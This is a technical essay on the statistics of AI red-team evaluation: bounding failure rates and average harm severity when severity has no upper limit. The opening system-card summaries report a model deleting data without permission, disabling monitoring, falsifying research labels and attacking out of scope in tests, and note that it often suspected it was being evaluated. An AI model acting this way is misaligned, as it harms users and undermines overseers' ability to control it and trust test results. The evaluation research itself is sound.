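Developers' system cards mostly report rates of yes-or-no judgments, so severity affects these rates through what counts as a failure. In Anthropic's tests of single harmful requests without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 did almost two points worse than Claude Opus 5. Most of the gap came from questions about illegal substances. In one case, the model refused to name an injection dose but then described how to make an injection safer. Anthropic's deliberately conservative grading counts this response as a failure and weights it the same as helping with an act of violence. For longer conversations, each risk area has its own rubric, and Anthropic warns readers not to compare scores across areas.

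The Fable 5.1 card also describes some outside tests. Trajectory Labs sent over 6,500 requests trying to reproduce known exploits and reported 11 candidate breaks. Four of the 11 ended in a working exploit, each with help from a weaker second model. 10a Labs ran over 6,700 prompts without getting anything an attacker could weaponize. Human attackers adapt their requests to earlier answers, so these totals are not counts of independent trials.

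For its GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI reran 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks in simulation, and an automated monitor rated the severity of any misaligned behavior from 0 to 4. Severity 3 means behavior that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without permission or disabling a monitoring system. Severity 4 requires the behavior to be part of a broader misaligned plan. The top grade therefore depends on apparent intent, so a careless deletion can stay at 3 whether it destroys a test folder or a hospital's records.

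The card gives counts for these results and for tests by two outside groups, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute. If the runs were independent, the Clopper-Pearson method would give the upper confidence bounds in the last column.

| GPT-6 Astra's behavior | Count | 95% ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Severity 3, simulated coding tasks | 34 of 54,218 | 0.083% |
| Severity 4, same tasks | 0 of 54,218 | 0.0055% |
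| Falsified data labels in simulated research (Apollo) | 17 of 10,000 | 0.25% |
| Same, when the prompt explained the harm of false labels | 0 of 20,000 | 0.015% |
| Out-of-scope attacks in simulated hacking tests (UK institute) | 60 of 499 | 15% |
| Same, with internet access more explicitly forbidden | 2 of 500 | 1.3% |

The ceilings account only for sampling error. OpenAI cautions that observing no failures does not establish reliability in other settings, and Apollo considers the low rates weak evidence because the model often mentioned that it might be under evaluation.

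OpenAI's counts also show how much the average severity depends on the number assigned to each grade. GPT-6 Astra received flags at severity 1 or 2 on 13.62% of the tasks and at severity 3 on 0.063%. If the grades count as 1, 2 and 3, the severity-3 flags contribute at most 1.4% of the average. If each grade counts ten times as much as the one below, they contribute between 4% and 32%, depending on the split between severity 1 and severity 2 among the milder flags.

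### Legal thresholds

Some laws define severe harm in natural units, such as deaths or dollars. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act sets its threshold for catastrophic risk at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" to include the death of one person. Harms at either threshold would get the top grade on the seven-point scale in *Safe for Whom?*.

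The probability of crossing such a line is an exceedance rate, so the binomial bounds apply. But applying them requires a judge who can tell from an output whether it would lead to 51 casualties or none.

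## What breaks when the quantity of interest is average severity?

Severity measured in deaths or dollars has no upper bound, so one output can change the average by any amount. The failure rate meets every stability condition because each failure adds exactly 1 to the count, but average severity fails most of them. It fails some at any tail index and others only when the tail is heavy enough.

The calculations below assume that prompts are independent, that one prompt in 1,000 produces a failure, and that failure severities follow a Pareto distribution unless stated otherwise. Then P(Y > s) = p·s^(−α) for s ≥ 1, with p = 0.001. The estimate is the sample mean Ȳ of n scores.

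### Where each condition fails

McDiarmid's inequality requires a fixed limit cᵢ on the effect of redrawing one prompt. A redraw changes Ȳ by |Yᵢ − Y′ᵢ|/n. For any limit c, the chance of a larger change is about 2p·(cn)^(−α), which is small but never zero, so no finite limit exists. Maurer's Bernstein-type bound also fails, because b, its limit on how far one observation can raise the statistic, is infinite. The total severity is self-bounding only if no score exceeds 1, and rescaling the scores to meet that limit requires a maximum score.

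The Efron-Stein bound, σ²/n, is infinite whenever α ≤ 2, however many prompts the tester runs. The jackknife standard error stays finite, but it shrinks more slowly than it would if the variance were finite. With α = 1.5, the sample variance typically grows in proportion to n^(1/3), so the standard error falls as n^(−1/3) instead of n^(−1/2). Halving the typical error then takes eight times as many prompts instead of four.

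With α = 2.5 the variance is finite, and Chebyshev's inequality works for a tester who knows it. The exponential Efron-Stein inequality still fails in the upper tail because V⁺ contains squared scores. Squaring halves the tail index:

P(Y² > s) = P(Y > √s) = p·s^(−α/2).

The squared scores therefore have a tail index of 1.25. V⁺ then has a finite mean but infinite variance, so it has no finite exponential moment.

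| Requirement | Exponential severities | Pareto, α = 2.5 | Pareto, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A maximum change per prompt (McDiarmid, self-bounding, Maurer) | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Finite E[Y²] (Efron-Stein with Chebyshev; lower tail of exponential Efron-Stein) | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| Finite exponential moment of V⁺ (upper tail of exponential Efron-Stein) | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Assumption 2 of the L_q stability theorem | Fails | Fails | Fails |
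| Finite exponential moment of Y (Chernoff's bound applied directly) | Holds | Fails | Fails |

"Holds" means only that the quantity is finite. To compute an interval, the tester also needs a number for it.

### One big jump

A cleverer proof could not restore an exponential bound on the upper tail. Severities are never negative, so Ȳ is at least as large as the worst score divided by n. Therefore

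P(Ȳ ≥ μ + t) ≥ P(worst score ≥ n(μ + t)) ≈ n·p·[n(μ + t)]^(−α)

when the right-hand side is small. It falls only as a power of t, and any exponential bound would eventually drop below it.

When severities have a power-law tail, a large deviation in the mean almost always comes from one extreme observation. *A One-Sided McDiarmid-Type Inequality for Heavy Tails via Reverse KL Tensorization* (Eshima, Esposito and Paudice, 2026) calls this the big-jump phenomenon. Suppose a tester runs 1,000 prompts. If severities have a light tail that falls off as e^(−(s−1)), the total severity exceeds 40 in about five tests in a trillion, most likely through eight or nine failures with severities of 4 or 5. If they have a Pareto tail with α = 1.5, the total exceeds 40 in about 0.4% of tests, almost always because of one failure. Sample B looks like such a test, with a total of 43.2 and one prompt that scored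 40.

### Why most samples fall below the true mean

The sample mean Ȳ is unbiased, so frequent underestimates must balance its rare, large overestimates. With α = 1.5, the true average severity is 0.003. Ȳ falls below that value in 72% of tests with 1,000 prompts, and below half of it in 54%.

Part of this imbalance comes from the rarity of failures, since 37% of the tests contain none. But running more prompts does not remove it. If the tail index α is between 1 and 2, the share of tests in which Ȳ falls below μ approaches 1/α as n grows, by the limit theorem for heavy-tailed sums. This limit is 67% for α = 1.5 and 91% for α = 1.1. The share approaches 50% only if α is 2 or more.

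A typical test underestimates average severity because it misses the most severe failures. With 100 failures and α = 1.5, the worst failure found typically has a severity of about 22, and failures more severe than that contribute 22% of the true mean. Reducing this missing share to 5% takes about 8,000 failures, or eight million prompts at a failure rate of 1 in 1,000.

Variance estimates have the same problem at higher tail indices. At α = 2.5 the squared scores have a tail index of 1.25, so about 80% of large samples give a jackknife variance below the true one. Halving the typical relative error of the jackknife variance takes 32 times as many prompts. Samples that lack the rare, very high scores tend to have both a low Ȳ and a low estimated variance, so their confidence intervals are centered too low and are too narrow.

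When α ≤ 1, as in many of the cyber-loss estimates, μ is infinite. Every sample mean is then too low, and no finite upper bound on μ is correct.

### Extensions of McDiarmid for lighter tails

Several researchers have replaced McDiarmid's fixed limits on the differences with conditions on their distribution. Conditions that allow heavier tails give intervals that widen faster as the permitted error rate δ shrinks.

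| Tail of the severities | Example | Growth of the width for small δ | Quantities the tester must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Gaussian | e^(−s²) | √log(1/δ) | A sub-Gaussian scale |
| Sub-exponential | e^(−s) | log(1/δ) | A sub-exponential scale |
| Stretched exponential | e^(−√s) | (log(1/δ))² | The scale and the exponent |
| Power law, α > 2 | Pareto, α = 2.5 | δ^(−1/q) for a chosen q < α | Variance and q-th moment |
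| Power law, 1 < α ≤ 2 | Pareto, α = 1.5 | δ^(−1/q) for a chosen q < α | A q-th moment with q < 2, or more about the tail |

*Almost-everywhere algorithmic stability and generalization error* (2013) uses a version of McDiarmid's inequality that allows one observation to change a statistic by more than a fixed limit in rare cases. In its simplified form, the change may exceed λ/n with probability at most e^(−Kn), for constants λ and K, and must always stay below some larger limit. Average severity meets neither condition. Redrawing one observation changes Ȳ by more than λ/n with probability P(|Y − Y′| > λ), which stays the same as n grows, and the change has no upper limit.

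Kontorovich (2013), in *Concentration in unbounded metric spaces and algorithmic stability*, drops the limit altogether. The inequality instead uses a sub-Gaussian diameter Δ, which for a score Y with an independent copy Y′ is the smallest number satisfying

E[e^(λ(Y − Y′))] ≤ e^(λ²Δ²/2) for every λ.

For an average, the result is

P(|Ȳ − μ| > t) ≤ 2·exp(−nt²/(2Δ²)).

This covers unbounded scores with tails like those of a normal distribution. Kontorovich applied it to learning rules and obtained what was apparently the first stability-based error bound for unbounded losses.

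Rare failures make Δ² much larger than the variance. For a 0/1 score with p = 0.001, the variance is 0.001 but Δ² is about 0.072, because the inequality has to hold for large λ, where the rare 1 dominates the expectation. With 1,000 prompts, the 95% half-width is 0.023, which is smaller than McDiarmid's 0.043 but much larger than the Clopper-Pearson upper limit of 0.003 for a sample with no failures.

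Maurer and Pontil (2021), in *Some Hoeffding- and Bernstein-type Concentration Inequalities*, extended this approach to sub-exponential scores. Let κ be the largest value of (E|Y − μ|ᵏ)^(1/k)/k over all k ≥ 1. For an average, one of their bounds is

P(Ȳ − μ ≥ t) ≤ exp(−nt²/(4e²κ² + 2eκt)),

and it holds for the lower tail as well. Suppose the severity of a failure is exponential with mean 1, so that μ = 0.001. Then κ is about 1/e, because very high moments determine it and the factor p hardly affects them. With 1,000 prompts, the 95% upper confidence bound is 0.11 above the sample mean. A second version uses a lower-order moment in the variance term and reduces this to 0.026 at best, which is still 26 times the true average. The bound is valid and exponential, yet nearly useless for rare failures.

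Proofs of this kind fail for heavier tails. Li and Liu (2024), in *Concentration and Moment Inequalities for General Functions of Independent Random Variables*, point out that these proofs all bound a moment generating function, which is infinite for heavy-tailed scores. Li and Liu instead bound the ordinary moments of the statistic by those of a sum of independent variables, then apply Markov's inequality. The resulting bound covers stretched-exponential tails but includes a factor that grows with log(n + 1). Kroshnin and Suvorikova (2025), in *Bernstein-type and Bennett-type inequalities for unbounded matrix martingales*, give explicit constants for the same class of tails, and a version that estimates the variance from data but still assumes the tail belongs to this class.

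The lognormal distribution fitted the epidemic and data-breach records about as well as a power law did. Its tail is heavier than that of any stretched exponential, but all its moments are finite, so it belongs with the power laws in the next group of bounds.

### When only a few moments are finite

Fuk and Nagaev worked out in the 1970s what happens to sums when only some moments exist. If the q-th moment is finite for some q > 2, the bound for an average has the form

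P(|Ȳ − μ| > t) ≤ A·E|Y − μ|^q/(n^(q−1)·t^q) + B·exp(−C·nt²/σ²),

where A, B and C depend only on q. The exponential term describes the ordinary fluctuation of many small contributions, as in the central limit theorem. The polynomial term allows for a big jump, and its dependence on n and t is the same as in the lower bound from the worst score, with q in place of α.

Li and Liu proved a bound of this form for general functions of independent observations. A related result of theirs assumes a finite moment of order 2 or higher, so it does not cover infinite variance, although they describe it as doing so. *Stability beyond bounded differences* (Lei, Bonnerjee and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar bound for learning rules whose sensitivity to one example has a finite q-th moment. Its simulations show the switch from the exponential to the polynomial regime. A fixed model has no sensitivity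 to training examples, but the terms that depend on the moments of the loss remain, as with the L_q theorem of Abou-Moustafa and Szepesvári.

An average is already a sum, so the new result's extension beyond sums does not help here. Li and Liu note that for sums their result recovers Nagaev's inequality only up to constants. Those constants matter a great deal for a test of 1,000 prompts.

The sharpest constants of the three are in Mollenhauer and Fiedler (2025), in *Fuk-Nagaev inequality in smooth Banach spaces*. Their proof cuts each observation off at a threshold. Below the threshold everything is bounded, so Chernoff's method applies. Above it, the q-th moment limits the expected size of the part that was cut off. The threshold rises as the permitted error rate falls, which produces the polynomial term. For q between 2 and 3, the half-width for an average at confidence level 1 − δ is

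σ·√(2·log(2/δ)/n) + c·(E|Y − μ|^q)^(1/q)·(2/(δ·n^(q−1)))^(1/q), with c = 1.2 + 1/(2q).

### The bound for 1,000 prompts

This example uses α = 2.5, n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, and assumes the tester knows the distribution exactly. The moment order q must be below 2.5, so one choice is q = 2.4.

1. The true average severity is μ = 0.001 × 2.5/1.5 = 0.0017. The variance is about 0.001 × 5 = 0.005, so σ = 0.071.
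2. The q-th moment is close to 0.001 × 2.5/(2.5 − 2.4) = 0.025, and its q-th root is 0.215.
3. The first term is 0.071 × √(2 × 3.69/1,000) = 0.006.
4. The second term is 1.41 × 0.215 × 0.083 = 0.025.

The half-width is 0.031, about 19 times the average severity being estimated. The interval is also far too conservative. Ȳ can't fall below μ by more than μ, which is smaller than the half-width, so the interval misses μ only when Ȳ exceeds it by more than 0.031. That happens in about 0.02% of tests, so the true coverage is about 99.98%.

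Changing q does little to narrow the interval. A value of 2.1 gives a half-width of 0.026. Moving q toward α widens the interval because the moment grows without limit, and at q = 2.49 the half-width is 0.063.

| Method, with the true moments supplied | 95% half-width |
|---|---|
| Chebyshev | 0.010 |
| Mollenhauer and Fiedler, q = 2.4 | 0.031 |
| Lei and colleagues, q = 2.4 | 0.14 |

Chebyshev's inequality is the oldest method in the table and gives the narrowest interval. The newer bounds are designed for very high confidence or very large samples. Mollenhauer and Fiedler's interval becomes narrower than Chebyshev's only at error rates below about one in a million or, at 95% confidence, with roughly 4 trillion prompts.

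A tester who knew the required moments could get a tighter upper bound on μ without running any prompts than any of these concentration bounds gives with 1,000 observations. Every failure here has a severity of at least 1, so Y never exceeds Y², and μ is at most E[Y²] = 0.005.

With α = 1.5, the variance is infinite and all three methods in the table fail. Lei and colleagues have a separate theorem for this case. Write Hᵢ = |Yᵢ − Y′ᵢ|/n for the change from redrawing prompt i. If the q-th moment of each Hᵢ is finite for some q between 1 and 2, then for any Q ≥ 1,

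P(|Ȳ − μ| > t) ≤ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ > t/Q) + 2·(e·Q^(q−1)·Σᵢ E[Hᵢ^q]/t^q)^Q.

The first sum is the chance that some single change is large, and the second term covers smaller changes that add up. With 1,000 prompts, q = 1.1 and Q = 4, the 95% half-width is 0.056, again about 19 times the true average, which is now 0.003. This bound requires the tester to know the tail probabilities of Y as well as a moment.

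According to Eshima and colleagues, this was the only earlier extension of McDiarmid's inequality they knew of that allowed infinite variance. Their bound decays exponentially, but only on one side. Lei and colleagues show that their own bound's polynomial rate is essentially the best possible, using a single observation whose change follows Student's t distribution with two degrees of freedom. The distribution's tail and their bound both fall as 1/t².

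### A bound with no moment assumption

The semi-empirical inequality of Kuzborskij and Szepesvári seems to avoid the problem, because it assumes only that the observations are independent. Its variance proxy averages each squared change over the fresh draw and the later observations, but keeps the observed value of the prompt being replaced:

V = Σₖ E[(Z − Z′ₖ)² | X₁, …, Xₖ].

For an average, Z − Z′ₖ = (Yₖ − Y′ₖ)/n. Write Yₖ − Y′ₖ as (Yₖ − μ) − (Y′ₖ − μ) and square it. Averaging over Y′ₖ removes the cross term and turns (Y′ₖ − μ)² into σ². This is the source of the unknown σ² in the formula given earlier:

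V = (1/n²)·Σₖ [(Yₖ − μ)² + σ²].

The proof rests on the inequality

E[exp(λ(Z − E[Z]) − λ²V/2)] ≤ 1 for every λ.

It needs no moment condition because V enters the exponent with a minus sign. A big jump in one score raises Z, but it also raises V through (Yₖ − μ)², which limits the exponential. The observed half of V therefore widens the interval after a big jump, while the σ² half, which does not come from the sample, widens it even if no big jump has occurred yet.

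If α ≤ 2, σ² is infinite, so V is infinite for every sample and the theorem does not bound the error. The theorem holds without any moment assumption, but it is useful only when the variance is finite.

With α = 2.5 and the true moments supplied, the bound performs well. In a clean sample every Yₖ is zero, so V = (μ² + σ²)/n = 0.000005. With the free parameter y again set to 1/n², the 95% half-width is 0.0083, slightly below Chebyshev's 0.010. Kuzborskij and Szepesvári also prove a version without y,

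|Z − E[Z]| ≤ 2√((V + E[V])·x) with probability at least 1 − √2·e^(−x),

which gives 0.014. It needs E[V] as well, and for an average E[V] = 2σ²/n.

A tester might replace μ and σ² with their sample estimates. In a clean sample both estimates are zero, so V = 0, only y is left, and the half-width becomes √(2·log 20)/n = 0.0024. With α = 1.5, the true average is 0.003, so the interval excludes the true average in every clean sample, which happens in 37% of tests. The half-width also doesn't depend on the unit of severity. If the tester changed the unit so that every severity became 1,000 times larger, the true average would be 3 and the interval would still end at 0.0024.

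Kuzborskij and Szepesvári do get a computable V in one application, where they estimate how well one decision rule would perform from data collected under another. The unbounded quantities there are weights, which are ratios of the two rules' probabilities for an action. The analyst knows both rules, so they can calculate the expected squares of the weights exactly, and the rewards stay between 0 and 1. In a red-team test with an open-ended severity scale, the unbounded quantity is the severity of the model's failures, and the tester is still trying to learn about its distribution.

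## Can the data alone ever put a ceiling on average severity?

If the severity scale has no upper limit, any valid ceiling on average severity requires a number that the sample cannot supply, such as the variance or a higher moment. Bahadur and Savage (1956) proved this in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems* for every rule that turns data into an interval.

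### A hidden failure in Sample A

Suppose a rule turns 1,000 severity scores into a 95% ceiling on μ. For Sample A, where every score is zero, the rule returns some finite number U. A model that fails on 0.299% of prompts, always with severity h, has an average severity of 0.00299·h and produces an all-zero sample slightly more than 5% of the time. If U = 1, a severity of h = 335 is enough to put the true average above the ceiling. The ceiling is then too low in more than 5% of tests, so the rule's coverage is below 95%.

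Rarer failures lower the rule's coverage much further. A model that fails on one prompt in a million with severity 2 million has an average severity of 2, and 99.9% of its samples look like A. With U = 1, the rule's coverage for this model is at most 0.1%. Raising U does not help, because a larger h lowers coverage in the same way.

*Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards (extended version)* (2024), which uses simulation to check random systems, gives a general construction. An event with probability τ and value v/τ adds v to the mean, and v can be any number. A sample without the event contains no information about v.

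### The theorem and its proof

The original theorem applies to any class of distributions on the real line in which every distribution has a finite mean, every real number is the mean of some distribution, and any mixture of two distributions is also in the class. For such a class, a test of whether the mean equals a given value never detects a false value more often than its permitted false-alarm rate. If that rate is 5%, a tester who ignored the data and rejected at random 5% of the time would do equally well. *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems* (Chen, 2023) explains that the theorem also covers testers who decide after each observation whether to continue, as long as they eventually stop.

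*Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (2021) states the result for non-negative scores, which include severity scores. If a 95% ceiling on the mean is valid for every distribution of non-negative scores with a finite mean, then the ceiling is infinite with probability at least 95%, whatever the true distribution. The paper cites the original theorem as proof, but that theorem requires the possible means to include every real number, and non-negative scores cannot have a negative mean. The result is still correct, and it can be proved directly by following the argument that Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026) use in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* for scores without a lower limit.

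1. Let F be any distribution of scores, with mean μ. Choose a target m above μ and a small probability ε.
2. Build a second distribution F′. With probability 1 − ε it draws a score from F, and with probability ε it returns the single score h = (m − (1 − ε)μ)/ε. The mean of F′ is exactly m.
3. The ceiling U is valid for F′, so under F′ the probability that U ≥ m is at least 95%.
4. A sample of n scores from F′ avoids the extra score h with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at least 1 − nε. Such a sample is an ordinary sample from F. Under F, therefore, the probability that U ≥ m is at least 0.95 − nε.
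5. This holds for every ε, however small, so under F the probability that U ≥ m is at least 95%. It also holds for every m above μ. Letting m grow without limit gives P(U = ∞) ≥ 95%.

One valid rule ignores the prompts and returns an infinite ceiling 95% of the time and zero the rest of the time. No valid rule returns a finite ceiling more often.

The second step also shows why the theorem doesn't apply to the failure rate. Mixing in a rare score can move the mean to any value above μ, but it changes the failure rate and every exceedance rate by at most ε. For this reason, Medarametla and Candès (2021) study medians and other quantiles instead of means in *Distribution-Free Conditional Median Inference*. The 0.299% ceiling on the failure rate from Sample A needs no assumption about the tail, but it doesn't bound how much harm the failures could do.

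### Some finite variance is not enough

Assuming that severities have a finite variance or a finite maximum does not put a ceiling on their average. The models that ruled out a ceiling for Sample A already satisfy this assumption. Each has only two possible scores, 0 and h, so its maximum is h and all its moments are finite. To exclude any of them, the assumption must specify a number, such as a maximum of 1,000. *Finite Sample Nonparametric Inference and Large Sample Efficiency* (Romano and Wolf, 2000) responds to the theorem by assuming a known range for the observations.

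Chen's notes show that the same reasoning applies to the variance and to the top of the range. No rule can compute, from the data alone, a finite upper limit on either one that holds with any fixed positive probability across all distributions. A tester who estimates a maximum from the sample and then applies McDiarmid's inequality is therefore still relying on a limit that the data cannot guarantee.

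Large samples do not solve the problem, because the number of prompts needed depends on the unknown distribution. A failure with probability one in 10 trillion per prompt has a 99.9% chance of not appearing in a test of 10 billion prompts.

### Why a lower bound survives

The proof does not rule out a lower bound on the mean. Mixing in a rare, very high score can raise the mean as far as we like, but a rare score cannot lower it much, because scores are never negative. If F has mean μ, then mixing in any non-negative score with probability ε leaves a mean of at least (1 − ε)μ. Halving the mean would therefore require an ε of at least 1/2, and we would see a change that large in a sample.

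Markov's inequality turns this into a lower confidence bound. The sample mean Ȳ is non-negative and has expected value μ, so

P(Ȳ ≥ 20μ) ≤ 1/20.

So Ȳ/20 is a 95% lower bound on μ for any distribution of severities. In Sample B, Ȳ is 0.0432, so the bound is 0.0022. This bound is crude, but the one-sided normal formula gives a negative number, −0.023, and has no guarantee.

Without the prompt that scored 40, the lower bound falls to about 0.0002. A lower bound that misses a severe failure is too cautious but still valid, while a ceiling estimated from the same data would be too low, which breaks its guarantee.

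### Leave-one-out duality

Better lower bounds come from better tests. To test whether μ is at most m, divide every score by m and write Xᵢ = Yᵢ/m. The hypothesis is then that the mean of X is at most 1. Zhu and Duchi (2026), in *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests*, test it for non-negative observations without any condition on moments or tails. They state the hypothesis in a leave-one-out form,

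E[Xᵢ | X₋ᵢ] ≤ 1 for every i,

where X₋ᵢ stands for all the scores except Xᵢ. Independent scores with mean at most 1 satisfy it. Near-copies of a prompt may not, because a high score on one copy raises the expected score on the other.

A p-value is a statistic T that falls to α or below with probability at most α whenever the hypothesis is true. Checking this directly means solving an optimization problem: among all distributions that satisfy the hypothesis, find the one that maximizes P(T ≤ α). The maximum has to be at most α. Searching all distributions is hopeless, so Zhu and Duchi use the dual problem, which assigns a multiplier to each constraint. The constraint on Xᵢ holds for each possible set of the other scores, so its multiplier is a function λᵢ(X₋ᵢ) ≥ 0 that may depend on every score except Xᵢ. It is enough to find multipliers for which

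α + Σᵢ λᵢ(X₋ᵢ)·(Xᵢ − 1) ≥ 1 whenever T ≤ α, and ≥ 0 otherwise,

for every possible set of non-negative scores. To see why, take expectations under the hypothesis. Given the other scores, λᵢ is a fixed number and Xᵢ − 1 has an expected value of at most zero. The left side therefore averages at most α. Since it is at least 1 whenever the test rejects and never negative, the probability of rejection is at most α.

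In gambling terms, a bettor starts with α dollars and stakes λᵢ on score i after seeing all the other scores. If the hypothesis is true, the bets are unfavorable, so rejections must be rare as long as the bettor can never go into debt and always holds at least one dollar when the test rejects. With a single score X, staking λ = α gives Markov's inequality, because the bettor ends with αX, which is at least 1 exactly when X ≥ 1/α.

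The Efron-Stein inequality uses how far a statistic moves when one observation is removed. In the dual problem, removing an observation only restricts what each multiplier may depend on. The proof doesn't require a limit on how far the statistic moves, so it still holds when one score is 4,000.

### Two tests and their lower bounds

Zhu and Duchi apply the framework to a likelihood-ratio statistic from 2003,

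T_nplr = min over t in [0, 1] of 1/Πᵢ(1 − t + tXᵢ).

For a fixed t, the product has an expected value of at most 1 under the hypothesis, so Markov's inequality makes its reciprocal a valid p-value. It had been an open question whether the reciprocal is still valid when we choose the best t after seeing the data. The multipliers come from the product rule. The derivative of the product with respect to t is a sum of terms, each (Xᵢ − 1) times the product without score i. Integrating from zero to the first t at which the product reaches 1/α gives a sum of nearly the required form. That value of t depends on Xᵢ, so Zhu and Duchi replace it with the corresponding value for the other scores, and show that this can only increase the sum. In *Combining e-values using demi-supermartingales*, Ming, Shen and Wang (2026) independently proved the same validity result in a different way.

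For Sample B, take m = 0.0026 and t = 0.002. The 997 zeros contribute a factor of 0.136 to the product, and the three failures contribute 1.92, 2.54 and 31.8. The product is 21, so the p-value is at most 0.048 and the test rejects an average severity of 0.0026 or less. Repeating this for other values of m gives a lower bound of about 0.0027.

The second statistic, T_bin+, extends the Clopper-Pearson method. If every score is either 0 or one fixed value, it equals the exact binomial p-value. In general, it is a ratio of two integrals of the product above with the largest score left out. It does better than T_nplr when the evidence comes from a few large scores, as in Sample B.

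| Method | 95% lower bound on μ, Sample B | Sample B without the 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Markov's inequality | 0.0022 | 0.0002 |
| T_nplr | 0.0027 | 0.0003 |
| T_bin+ | 0.0042 | 0.0005 |

Taking the smaller of two p-values usually inflates the false-alarm rate, but it does not here because Zhu and Duchi combine the two sets of multipliers into one that certifies the minimum. Ming, Ramdas and colleagues (2026) report in *A triply efficient finite-sample confidence interval for bounded means* that, for independent scores, a p-value Gaffke proposed in 2005 is never larger than T_nplr.

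### What the tests can detect

The optimality results concern power, the probability that a test rejects when the true mean is above 1. Zhu and Duchi measure how far the true distribution Q is from the hypothesis with the squared Hellinger distance,

H² = ½∫(√dQ − √dP)²,

where P is the closest distribution with mean at most 1. The distance is 0 if the two are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. If nH² shrinks to zero as n grows, the power of any valid test is at most α in the limit. If nH² grows without bound, the power of both T_nplr and T_bin+ approaches 1. Neither result assumes anything about moments.

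When the variance is finite and the mean exceeds 1 by an amount of order 1/√n, T_bin+ reaches the best possible limiting power, which equals that of the usual one-sided test for a normal mean. T_nplr has less power because, at the 5% level, it behaves like a normal test with a cutoff of 2.45 standard errors instead of 1.645, which gives it a false-alarm rate of about 0.7%. These are large-sample results, and they do not establish that either test is the best for three failures in 1,000 prompts.

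Even an optimal test will usually miss a failure that is rare enough. Suppose a model fails on one prompt in a million, with severity 1 billion. Its average severity is 1,000, but its severity distribution is almost identical to that of a model that never fails. With 1,000 prompts, a valid 5% test of whether the average is zero rejects at most 5.1% of the time for this model. The lower bound on average severity remains valid but is usually zero.

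Zhu and Duchi suggest that a firm might use such methods to certify that mean revenue exceeds a launch threshold, or that mean expenditure stays within a budget. A test of this kind can certify only the first. It can show that spending exceeds the budget, but when it fails to reject, spending may still be too high. Similarly, a regulator could use T_bin+ to show that a model exceeds a permitted level of average harm, but a developer could not use it to show that the model complies.

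### Are the counterexamples artificial?

The proof relies on distributions with one isolated, enormous score, and a developer may reasonably doubt that real models behave that way. Simulations on more ordinary distributions can look reassuring. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* tests a ceiling that uses an estimate of the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). The ceiling had valid coverage for gamma, squared-t and lognormal losses, including heavy-tailed cases where the normal formula's coverage was far too low.

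But that ceiling fails on the earlier population of fairly common mild failures and very rare severe ones. In a typical sample with no severe failure, the estimated coefficient of variation is about 10 and the 95% ceiling is about 0.03, below the true average severity of 0.11. A chatbot that sometimes gives rude answers and very rarely gives a working weapon design would have this kind of distribution.

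Smooth distributions cause the same problem. Suppose the developer knows that failure severities follow a Pareto distribution with a finite mean, but does not know the tail index α. A failure rate of 0.299% is compatible with Sample A, which makes the average severity 0.00299·α/(α − 1). This is 0.009 for α = 1.5, 0.3 for α = 1.01 and 3 for α = 1.001, and it grows without limit as α approaches 1. Sample A contains no failures, so it cannot be used to distinguish these values of α. They are all plausible, since many of the estimates of α for cyber losses are below 1.

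If a rule returns a ceiling of 0.01 for Sample A, the developer has to know enough to rule out every distribution that has an average above 0.01 and produces a clean sample more than 5% of the time.

| Possible failure rate | Chance of a clean sample of 1,000 | Mean severity of a failure to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| 0.299% | 5% | above 3.3 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | above 10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | above 100 |
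| 1 in 1 million | 99.9% | above 10,000 |

A maximum for the severity scale, or a value for one of its moments, could rule these cases out. Evidence that the model lacks the knowledge to cause harm above some level could also rule them out, for example evidence that it cannot design a working weapon even when it tries. The 1,000 harmless outputs in Sample A are not such evidence, because a refusal does not show how much harm the model could have done.

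## What can be bounded once a cap or a moment is assumed?

Bahadur and Savage's theorem shows that data alone cannot give an upper bound on average severity, but assuming a single number, such as a cap on severity or a limit on one of its moments, can be enough.

A cap is useful even if severity has no maximum, because a tester can split the average at any severity M:

μ = E[min(Y, M)] + ∫_M^∞ P(Y > s) ds.

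The capped average, E[min(Y, M)], counts every failure worse than M as if its severity were M. Each trial then contributes between 0 and M, so a sample can give a valid upper confidence bound on the capped average. The rest of the expected severity is the harm above M, which equals the integral of P(Y > t) from t = M to infinity. This integral is zero if the severity scale ends at M. Otherwise, the tester has to make an assumption about it.

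The harm above M can be negligible or most of the total. With a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 and M = 100, it makes up 0.04% of average severity for a Pareto tail with α = 2.5, 7% for α = 1.5, and 57% for α = 1.1. If α is 1 or less, the average harm above M is infinite.

### Ceilings on the capped average

McDiarmid's inequality puts the 95% ceiling at M·√(ln 20/(2n)) above the sample average, even if every score is zero. Empirical Bernstein bounds, which Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, sharpened, use the sample variance s² instead of the worst case. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives the one-sided form. For scores between 0 and M, the ceiling is

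Ȳ + s·√(2·ln(2/δ)/n) + 7M·ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)).

The last term guards against a sample variance that is too low. In a clean sample s is zero, and only this term remains.

Betting intervals, the subject of *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020), treat each candidate m for the capped average as a game. A bettor starts with one dollar and bets on each prompt that its score will be below m. If the bettor stakes a fraction t of the current wealth, the score Y multiplies that wealth by

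1 − t + t·(M − Y)/(M − m).

If the true capped average is m or more, the bets are fair or unfavorable, so the chance that the tester's wealth ever reaches $20 is at most 5%. If it does reach $20, the tester rules out m. The tester may stop the test at any time, which the Clopper-Pearson bound does not allow. The interval has no closed form, and *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) identifies the choice of stakes as the main influence on its performance. Staking everything is best if all the scores are zero, but then a single score at the cap reduces the tester's wealth to zero. For a sample of fixed size, the tester can choose the best constant t afterwards, which gives the statistic T_nplr from the previous section, applied to M − Y instead of Y.

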